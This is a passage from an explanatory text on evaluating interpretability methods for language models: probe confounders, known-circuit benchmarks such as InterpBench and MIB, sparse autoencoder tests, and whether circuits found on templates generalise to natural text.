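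The accuracy figures show that a high score doesn't require the concept, but the similarity of 0.62 is harder to interpret. The second probe's training images were selected using the first probe, so their directions were likely to agree somewhat regardless of what the first probe had learned. Some false positives may also resemble the object. A donkey could partly activate the network's representation of horses, and a probe trained on donkeys would then recover part of the right direction. To measure the effect of the selection, one could select images by their score along an unrelated direction, train a probe on them, and compare its direction with the unrelated one in the same way.

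The film researcher can adapt the method by collecting the negative reviews that her probe labels as positive. If most of them mention awards, she has found a likely confounder, and she can test it with an anti-correlated set.

A confounder of this kind turned up in a study of film-review sentiment. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced a sentiment probe's score in Gemma-2-2B back to sparse features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. The most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was almost equally active on positive and negative prompts, so it probably detects the kind of text rather than its sentiment. Another feature responded to positive superlatives, even when the words were part of a name.

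### Information that the model doesn't need

A probe may correctly detect a property that the model does not use for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense had the same value in every example. Tense could not help with the task, but probes could still read it from the trained models' representations. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the property instead varied at random, independently of the right answer, probes still did considerably better than chance.

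A model trained only to sort reviews by topic might therefore give an accurate sentiment probe, although sentiment is irrelevant to its task.

Palit and colleagues tested whether a model uses what a probe detects by comparing the features that contribute to the probe's score with those that contribute to the model's next token. For toxicity, removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Removing the features that contributed only to the token changed the token every time and left the score at 101.8. They conclude that the model uses separate mechanisms to represent a concept and to produce its output.

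This separation comes partly from the choice of features, because each group excludes features that contribute to both. Removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score by 66.0 and changed the token in 38% of cases. The separation was also weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features changed 25% of the tokens. And a prompt's next word may not depend on whether the text is toxic, so a stronger test would use prompts where it does, such as "This comment is". A model that uses its representation of toxicity would then have to change its answer.

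### Programs compiled into transformers

The checks so far can expose a bad result, but they can't confirm that a proposed mechanism is right. Researchers can test a method for finding mechanisms by applying it to a network whose mechanism is known.

*Tracr* (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) produces such networks without training. It takes a program written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and calculates weights that implement it. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "x a x b", it outputs 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The compiled network marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, and an attention head averages these marks over all positions so far. Because the compiler sets what each component does, researchers know the circuit exactly.

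However, compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and that compiled networks never store several features in overlapping directions, which trained networks are thought to do. A circuit-finding method could do well on compiled networks because so few components are active.

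The alternative is to test methods against circuits that people have found in real models, but these circuits are an unreliable standard. Gupta and colleagues checked the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small by replacing one component's activation at a time with its activation from another sentence. Components in the published circuit had a larger effect on average (0.028 against 0.009), but some outside it had larger effects than some inside it. They left the first layer's MLP out of this comparison because the original study had not examined it, although its effect was 0.999. Scoring against the published circuit would penalise a method for including this MLP, even though including it is reasonable.

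### Training a network to follow a known circuit

*InterpBench* therefore trains 86 small, ordinary-looking transformers, each to carry out a given program. Most of the programs are simple operations on sequences, such as reversing a list or labelling tokens as positive, negative or neutral according to emojis, but one is a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

One example of the training uses a program that adds three numbers in two steps, first a + b and then the total. The researcher assigns the first step to one attention head and the second to another, and gives the remaining heads no role. Each training iteration uses two inputs, such as 2 + 3 + 4 and 5 + 1 + 7, and three kinds of loss.

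One loss is the usual one, which requires the network to answer 9 for the first input. Another enforces the assignment. Replacing the first input's a + b with the second input's in the program gives 6 + 4 = 10, so the network must also answer 10 when it runs on the first input with the assigned head's activation taken from the second. This kind of training, called interchange intervention training, predates *InterpBench*.

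The third loss, which Gupta and colleagues added, keeps the other heads from affecting the answer. They replace the activation of a head that has no assigned role, and the answer must remain 9. Without this loss, the network can use components that aren't in the program. For example, two extra heads might contribute +a and −a to the result. These contributions cancel in normal use and whenever the researcher intervenes only on the assigned heads, so the older training doesn't penalize them. Replacing just one of the two heads changes the answer, which the third loss penalizes.

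Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe a possible flaw in this loss in a post on networks with several known circuits. If training replaces only one idle head at a time, the network could learn to use the others as backups. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore replaced a random half of the idle components, on average, at each step. *InterpBench* adopted this change for the 69 models added after its main evaluation. Anders and Garriga-Alonso also trained several circuits to share one MLP, to get neurons that respond to unrelated things, as many do in language models, but they did not have time to check whether such neurons had formed.

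In the 16 main models of *InterpBench*, replacing an idle component's activation with its activation from another input changed at most 9% of the answers, and usually none. The models also looked more like ordinarily trained networks than compiled networks did. For one task, the KL divergence between the model's weights and those of an ordinarily trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled network (0 means identical distributions).

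But the answer key is accurate mainly for the kind of intervention used in training. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all idle components with their average activations at once, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. Accuracy on computing the fraction of x's fell to zero, because nearly every output moved by more than the permitted 0.05. Setting single idle components to zero also changed many answers in some models. Idle components can therefore still supply a constant that the rest of the network relies on. A method that uses zeros or averages might include them in the circuit and be penalized for it, even though they matter under that intervention.

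### How circuit-finding methods scored

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on the 16 main models. ACDC, the automated search by Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose removal makes little difference. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches off as many components or connections as possible while preserving the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several points.

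The score is an AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the true circuit above one outside it. The table compares ACDC with each of the other methods, and the middle column gives the chance that a randomly drawn ACDC score is higher than a randomly drawn score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
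|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.028 |

ACDC did clearly better than plain EAP and component masks, but only slightly better than the other two methods. For connection masks, the p-value of 0.028 seems to conflict with the near-even figure of 0.54, but it would make sense if the test compared the methods model by model, since a small advantage can be consistent across models. An earlier comparison on a few tasks, which relied partly on circuits found by humans, had not shown whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better.

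The models' training may have influenced this ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in these models were very small, possibly because the models had been trained until every intervention gave the right answer. Small gradients could disadvantage plain EAP and subnetwork probing, which both rely on gradients, whereas ACDC measures the effect of removing each connection. The models are also all tiny, and each performs only one task. *InterpBench* is therefore more useful for showing that a method fails than for predicting which method will work best on a large language model.

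### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* compares methods mainly on real language models. Mueller and colleagues chose four tasks. Two are well studied: indirect object sentences (40,000 examples) and addition and subtraction (about 75,000). The others are 260 multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the answer stated in the prompt, and about 7,500 school science questions from an existing test.

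Every example comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, the second inputs used for patching, so that all methods are tested on the same comparisons. There is a public test set and a private one. The private indirect object sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data, so a method can't score well by fitting particular names. Researchers submit their circuits or features and never see these sentences.

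In the track for circuits, the basic measure is faithfulness, which has the same form as the normalised patching effect:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference between the original answer and the counterfactual one, and "empty" means that every component has its counterfactual activation. A circuit with the same logit difference as the full model has f = 1. The benchmark measures f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculates the area between the resulting curve and f = 1. The best possible value is 0. Another measure, the area under the curve, favours components that improve performance.

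Mueller and colleagues also trained an *InterpBench*-style network with a known indirect object circuit, so they could calculate an AUC as before. The table gives the results of six methods on this network and on three pairs of language model and task, with random circuits for comparison.

| Method | Known circuit, AUC (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
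|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Random circuit | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

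Mueller and colleagues rate EAP-IG with gradients averaged over inputs as the best method overall, across all models and both area measures. Exact patching, which EAP only approximates, had the best result in GPT-2 Small but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. They suggest it did poorly there because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

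The known-circuit column comes from a single network, so small differences in it mean little. Random scores should average 0.5 on this network but averaged 0.44. Plain EAP also did well on it, although it had done badly on the 16 models of *InterpBench*. A faithful circuit also isn't necessarily the true one. Information flow routes, a method that compares what one component writes with what another reads, was as good as input-averaged EAP-IG at recovering the known circuit but far worse at reproducing the language models' behaviour.

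The area measure also gives little weight to small circuits, which are the easiest to understand. If a method's circuits recover none of the behaviour until they contain 10% of the connections, and all of it from then on, the area is only 0.1, which is better than input-averaged EAP-IG's score on the colour questions. Faithfulness at 1% or 2% of the connections is a more useful measure for anyone who wants a circuit small enough to read.

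### Finding a variable instead of a circuit

The other track is about locating where a model stores a particular intermediate result. For the multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues propose that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then retrieves the letter at that position. Position and letter normally coincide, so the counterfactual inputs change both. Suppose the original question labels its options A to D and the right answer is D, while the counterfactual labels them P to S and the right answer is Q, in second place. The model should answer B to the original question if a researcher transfers only the position from the counterfactual, and Q if she transfers the letter.

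DAS, which here learned its directions from the proposed variables, performed best. On the colour questions in Gemma-2 2B, its interventions on the position variable gave the predicted answer 79% of the time, averaged over layers. The figure was 56% for selecting individual dimensions of the activation, 48% for selecting sparse autoencoder features, and 43% for transferring the whole activation. Across the benchmark, autoencoder features were generally no better than the untransformed dimensions. DAS again had the advantage of being trained on the task, but the untransformed dimensions did not have that advantage over the autoencoders.

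No method convincingly found the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Replacing the carry in 17 + 25, which is 1, with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Gemma-2 2B the results were at chance, and in Llama-3.1 8B intervening at the best layer gave the predicted answer 66% of the time. The models may not use a carry, or they may represent it in a way that these methods can't detect. This result is less informative than a failure on *InterpBench* would be, because nobody knows whether these models have a carry variable.

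Teams in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, which used the same benchmark, improved on some of these baselines by combining methods to find circuits and by using non-linear transformations of the activations to locate variables.

### Autoencoders against known attributes

A poor score for autoencoder features could mean that the autoencoder is bad or that no features could do better. To distinguish these, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a reference set of features from the attributes of indirect object sentences. Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that should complete it, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. The feature for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that answer minus the average over all sentences:

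u(answer = Mary) = average(activation | answer = Mary) − average(activation)

An activation should then be roughly the overall average plus one feature for each attribute. Subtracting the feature for John and adding the one for Mary should change the model's answer from John to Mary. Makelov and colleagues compared the model's next token after this edit with its next token after patching in the activation from the corresponding sentence about Mary. They could make this comparison because the crossed dataset contains such a sentence for every edit. The reference features reproduced the activations well enough for the task and allowed precise edits.

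Makelov and colleagues tested whether the autoencoders could make the same edits by removing only one feature and adding another. This limit alone doesn't guarantee a fair test, because an autoencoder with about 100,000 features could have one for each combination of the three attributes. Swapping one of these features for another would give perfect edits, but it would overwrite the whole activation instead of changing one attribute. They therefore also measured how much of the activation each edit removed.

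On this test, standard autoencoders trained on indirect object sentences were clearly worse than the reference features. Two newer designs, gated and top-K autoencoders, were competitive with the reference features, especially when the method could choose the best features for each edit regardless of what they appeared to represent. Standard autoencoders trained on ordinary web text did worse still. As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained an autoencoder with its feature directions frozen at their random starting values. Its edits were much less successful, so the good results depend on the learned directions.

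This is compatible with the weak autoencoder results in *MIB*, which used publicly available autoencoders trained on general text. The successful autoencoders were trained only on sentences from a single task, whose three attributes account for most of the variation, and the top-K versions used exactly three features for each activation. The settings of an autoencoder for film reviews would not match the data in this way. To compute reference features, a researcher would also need to know which attributes of a review the model uses. For indirect object sentences, an earlier circuit study had identified those attributes. Makelov and colleagues found the choice of attributes crucial, because not every set describes the model's activations well.

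## Whether findings carry over to ordinary text

The checks described so far test whether a direction or circuit explains the model's behaviour on the sentences in the dataset. A finding that passes all of them may still not carry over to ordinary text, because the model may handle sentiment differently in a newspaper review, for example.

### What narrow data can hide

Suppose the film researcher finds an attention head that copies praise from the adjective to the end of her template, and patching confirms that the head affects the answer. In web text, the same head might mostly copy names and dates, and handle praise in one case out of a thousand. Her results for the templates would still be correct, but calling it a "sentiment head" would be misleading. Switching it off to remove a sentiment bias would damage many other abilities.

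Controlled datasets can hide a direction's sensitivity to other properties, because they hold those properties constant. Suppose a researcher uses templates to find a direction for sentiment, and a text's score along it is s + 0.3f, where s is 1 for praise and −1 for complaint, and f measures formality. If all the templates are equally formal, 0.3f is constant and the direction separates the classes perfectly. In ordinary text, f might range from −5 to 5. Very informal praise would then score 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and a very formal complaint would score −1 + 1.5 = 0.5.

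The objection matters most to researchers who want to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. Sharkey and colleagues say someone understands a network's decisions if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve other practical goals with it. A description of one dataset may not be enough to make such predictions. Similarly, a chemist may know that protein A has blocked protein B in every sample so far, but to predict what happens when protein C is present, she needs to know how strongly each protein binds.

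*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which examined circuits for six tasks in five models, provides direct evidence that components have several functions. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLPs, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. Circuits of single neurons were more specific to their tasks, but they varied much more between samples of the same task.

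### A neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how one dataset can suggest the wrong meaning for a component. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, and treated each number as a neuron. They then looked at the sentences that activated a neuron most.

The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and described an event, and the top sentences from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Each corpus alone would have suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

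The same thing happened with other neurons, which had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four corpora. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or randomly chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sets for neurons and in 14% of the randomly chosen sets. They also found patterns in 82% of the top-ranked sets for random directions, so a clear pattern is no evidence that the model uses a direction for anything.

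Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the arrangement of sentences in activation space. Each corpus occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a subject, even if the direction doesn't represent that subject. In another corpus, the furthest sentences are different and may share a different subject. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, since one found about three times as many patterns per direction as another.

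Some directions did have a consistent relationship with words. The researchers sorted the sentences of each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation, then checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In a single corpus, it did so for 23% to 30% of the combinations of neuron and word, compared with 1.7% by chance. Most of these relationships didn't hold in all four corpora. Only 1.9% of combinations showed a steady rise or fall in every corpus, though this is still far above the one in 60⁴ ≈ 13 million expected by chance if the corpora were independent. The words involved most often were common ones such as "can" and "is".

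The study covers one old model and relies on reading top-ranked sentences. Patching gives stronger evidence about what a component does, but its results can also depend on the prompts.

### The indirect object circuit on new prompts

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 Small completes "John gave a drink to" by finding the repeated name and outputting the other one. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this explanation on prompts where it should fail. One type of prompt adds "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink, so both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues had tested the full model on prompts like this. A second type also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary, the right answer, occurs three times.

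The table gives the average logit difference between the right and wrong names. The extended circuit adds connections to the original one, and the percentages compare each circuit with the full model.

| Times "Mary" occurs | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 (90%) | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 (129%) | 1.62 (77%) |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 (259%) | 0.97 (79%) |

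The original circuit does better on the new prompts than the full model, so it doesn't explain the model's behaviour there. It does better because researchers test a circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages. The original circuit has a path to the repetition-detecting heads only from the second "John", because no other name was repeated in the original data, so on the new prompts these heads receive no information about the repeated "Mary". In the full model they receive that information, and it makes the right answer less likely. A researcher who checked only whether the circuit still gave the right answer would have wrongly concluded that it generalised.

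Nainani and colleagues then added the missing connections, ten for each extra "Mary". The extended circuits use the same 26 heads, and 110 of their 120 or 130 connections come from the original. Some of this overlap results from starting with the original circuit, but a new round of patching also pointed to the same heads. The heads therefore carried over to the new prompts, but the three-step explanation didn't, because it doesn't specify which of two repeated names the model will suppress. The order of the names seems to partly determine this, since the model did better when the right name came first, and one early head attended mainly to whichever name came first.

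### Many wordings, several circuits

Later studies compared circuits across more varied prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* used 32 versions of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter. It found a circuit for each version and tested that circuit on other versions of the same task. In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions tested across three models, each version's circuit worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given box. A circuit found on questions about the first object recovered 93% of Qwen2.5-7B's behaviour on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

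Mixing versions in one dataset doesn't solve the problem, because a circuit can score well on the whole dataset even if the model uses different mechanisms for different parts of it. The same researchers combined arithmetic with the box task in equal parts and found a single circuit that recovered 92% of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour on arithmetic and 70% on boxes. The circuits found for each task alone failed on the other task. Most of the mixed circuit's connections belonged to only one of these two circuits, so it was largely two mechanisms joined together.

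In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, researchers found a separate circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 sentences testing subject-verb agreement. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The researchers argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. In one example, patching a circuit to encourage plural verbs made singular verbs more likely in another sentence.

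Smaller changes of wording usually matter less. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. After the instructions for one task were reworded, the overlap was 74.9%, about as high as between circuits from two halves of the original data. Also renaming the labels of the prompt's fields lowered the overlap by another 10 to 25 points. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), 73% of the relevant attention heads were the same for two styles of prompt. In *Query Circuits* (2025), circuits of 500 connections from different paraphrases of one randomly chosen question had only 66 connections in common.

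Activations can also be stable under rewording. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) modelled how Llama3-8B's activations change when the prompt asks about a story's emotion instead of its topic. In most layers, the change was largely the same for three paraphrases of the emotion question.

The studies disagree partly because they define "the same circuit" differently. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced both the components in a circuit and the signals that pass between them. On indirect object sentences in several languages, models reused components, but the signals often differed by language, so two prompts can use the same heads in different ways. In English, GPT-2's circuits depended strongly on the order of the names, while Pythia's depended on smaller details of wording.

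Overlap also poorly predicts whether a circuit will work on new prompts. Among the 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 when circuits transferred both ways and 0.55 when they transferred only one way. Running the circuit on the new prompts tests this more directly.

### What a narrow result can support

These findings limit what researchers can claim from narrow data, but some claims still hold. A claim limited to the dataset, such as "In GPT-2 Small, these heads move the name when exactly one name is repeated", remains true whatever the heads do on other text. One dataset can also refute a general claim. If a model combines "never" and "superb" correctly in a controlled dataset, and the checks rule out a shortcut, then the model can do more than add up positive and negative words. Claims that a component is *the* mechanism for sentiment, or serves no other purpose, need evidence from many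 kinds of text.

Another response is to train a small model on the narrow task, as in the modular addition study. The narrow data then covers everything the model learned, so its components have no hidden role in other text. It remains uncertain whether a large language model works in a similar way, which depends partly on how realistic the training data is.

For an existing model, the researcher can widen the dataset one variable at a time. Nainani and colleagues changed how often the right name occurred and could trace the circuit's failure to particular missing connections. If they had switched straight to newspaper text, the circuit might also have failed, but there would have been hundreds of possible causes.

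A finding from templates can also hold on natural text. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia-1b predicts "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Using only sentences of this form, they found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. They then tested it on other sentence structures and on 80 Wikipedia sentences, writing the matching singular or plural version of each by hand.

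| Test sentences | Preference lost when the circuit is averaged out | Shift when the circuit's activations are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original structure | 78% | 83% |
| "Who" or "that" clause, noun as its subject | 86% | 89% |
| "Who" or "that" clause, noun as its object | 76% | 80% |
| No words between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The last column gives the shift as a share of the difference in the model's preference between the two sentences in a pair. On the Wikipedia sentences, the model's average preference for the original verb fell from 4.29 to −3.75 when the subject changed number, a difference of 8.04. An 82% shift takes the preference to 4.29 − 0.82 × 8.04 = −2.3, so swapping this small circuit was enough to reverse the average choice of verb.

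This result is compatible with the separate circuits in GPT-2 Small because the models differ, and because one head may carry most of the information in every template while many minor connections vary. Yao and colleagues also found that the circuit failed on templates with an added adverb.

The circuit is also specific to one stage of one model's training. Early in training, Pythia-1b relied mainly on two attention heads in its last layer. Later in training, a head two layers below became the most important, although accuracy stayed above 90%. The three most important heads also changed between early training and the end in ten versions of a smaller Pythia model, each trained from a different random starting point. Researchers who use a later checkpoint therefore need to repeat the test, even if the model's answers look the same.

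### From new words to human reviews

The film researcher can test her sentiment direction on text that becomes gradually less like her templates. She should choose the direction, the layer and the score that separates positive from negative before she starts, and keep them fixed. Otherwise she may adjust them at every step and end up testing several directions. As in the earlier check on unseen words and frames, the model must still distinguish positive from negative text at each step.

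| Step | What is new | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen words | Adjectives in the old frames | The direction depends on particular words or on something they share, such as frequency |
| Unseen frames | Sentence structure and position of the adjective | It depends on position, punctuation or grammar |
| Model-written text | Several sentences, many topics, opinions expressed through events | It detects explicit praise words, or she is reading the wrong token |
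| Human text | Irony, mixed opinions, errors and unplanned topics | It misses ways of expressing sentiment that the earlier texts lacked, or the labels are unreliable |

The private names in the *MIB* benchmark serve the same purpose as the unseen words in the first row. If the direction fails on the unseen words, the researcher should first check whether the failing adjectives are unusually rare or split into several tokens.

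A direction may still separate positive from negative reviews when its accuracy falls on new frames. A new frame can add the same amount to every score, so that all the reviews count as positive and accuracy falls to 50%. If the positive reviews still rank above the negative ones, only the cut-off is wrong. Researchers can check this with the AUC, which depends only on the ranking.

The researcher tests on model-written reviews before human-written ones because she can still choose each review's topic and length, and combine each choice with each sentiment. As before, she should use at least two models to write the reviews. If the direction works on reviews that state an opinion but fails on reviews that only describe events, she can limit her claim to stated opinions.

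Human-written reviews differ from synthetic ones in many ways at once, as in Tigges and colleagues' treebank test. To narrow down the cause of a failure, the researcher can keep the prompt ending from the synthetic dataset, start with one-sentence reviews and ask people to relabel the failed examples. If the raters disagree about 10% of the labels, even a perfect direction can't be expected to score 100%.

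She should also fit a new direction to a separate set of human reviews. If the template direction scores 70% on human text and the new one scores 92%, the model's activations contain information about the labels that the template direction doesn't capture. If the new direction scores only 72%, the templates are probably not the main problem. The layer could be unsuitable, or the model might not represent sentiment along a single direction in these reviews. But a direction fitted to ordinary reviews can also reflect their length or topic, so part of the gap between 70% and 92% may have nothing to do with sentiment.

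The final step also partly addresses the worry about unlimited templates. A random sample of 400 reviews from one website can be used to estimate the direction's accuracy on that website without listing every possible wording. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. The estimate doesn't measure accuracy on other websites, and the direction could fail on every review of a rare kind without lowering the estimate much.

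### Keeping only the examples the model gets right

Researchers often drop the examples a model gets wrong, because a mechanism for a behaviour should be visible only where the behaviour occurs. This can make the direction seem to carry over to human-written reviews better than it does. A model might get 98% of the template reviews right and 75% of the human ones. After filtering, its accuracy is 100% on both, and the remaining human reviews are likely to be the plain ones that most resemble the templates.

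Dropping the reviews the model gets wrong can change the average effect a lot. Suppose the model gets 75% of the human reviews right, and patching along the direction has an effect of 0.8 on those and 0.2 on the others. The average is 0.8 with filtering and 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65 without it. Researchers should report both averages and how many examples they dropped at each step.

Filtering out the pairs a model gets wrong can make a guessing model look competent. A model that guesses gets both members of a matched pair right a quarter of the time, so about 100 of 400 pairs would remain, and its accuracy on those would be perfect. The share of pairs that remain is therefore a better sign of ability than accuracy after filtering. Yao and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right verb in both sentences. Early in training, their models always preferred the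 singular verb. This would score 50% on a balanced set of single sentences, but the models scored below 2% on pairs.

A model can also give the right answer by only a small margin. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* measures a circuit's error relative to the size of the model's response to the change of input. For one sentence, the error was 0.27 with 31 connections and rose to about 80 in a larger circuit. The worst errors usually occurred where the model's response was close to zero, because dividing by it inflated a small difference. Removing wrong answers leaves many of these weak responses in the data. Removing every weak response as well would limit the result to the easiest text.

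A model's wrong answers can be useful evidence. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* chose the indirect object task partly because GPT-2 Small gets some sentences right and others wrong. In the film study, the text's sentiment and the model's classification differ only when the model is wrong, so errors can help show which of the two the direction tracks. Suppose the model classifies a sarcastic complaint as positive. If the complaint also scores as positive along the direction, the direction may track the model's classification. If it scores as negative, the activations contain the right information, and the error probably arises in a later step or in a part of the model that doesn't use this direction.
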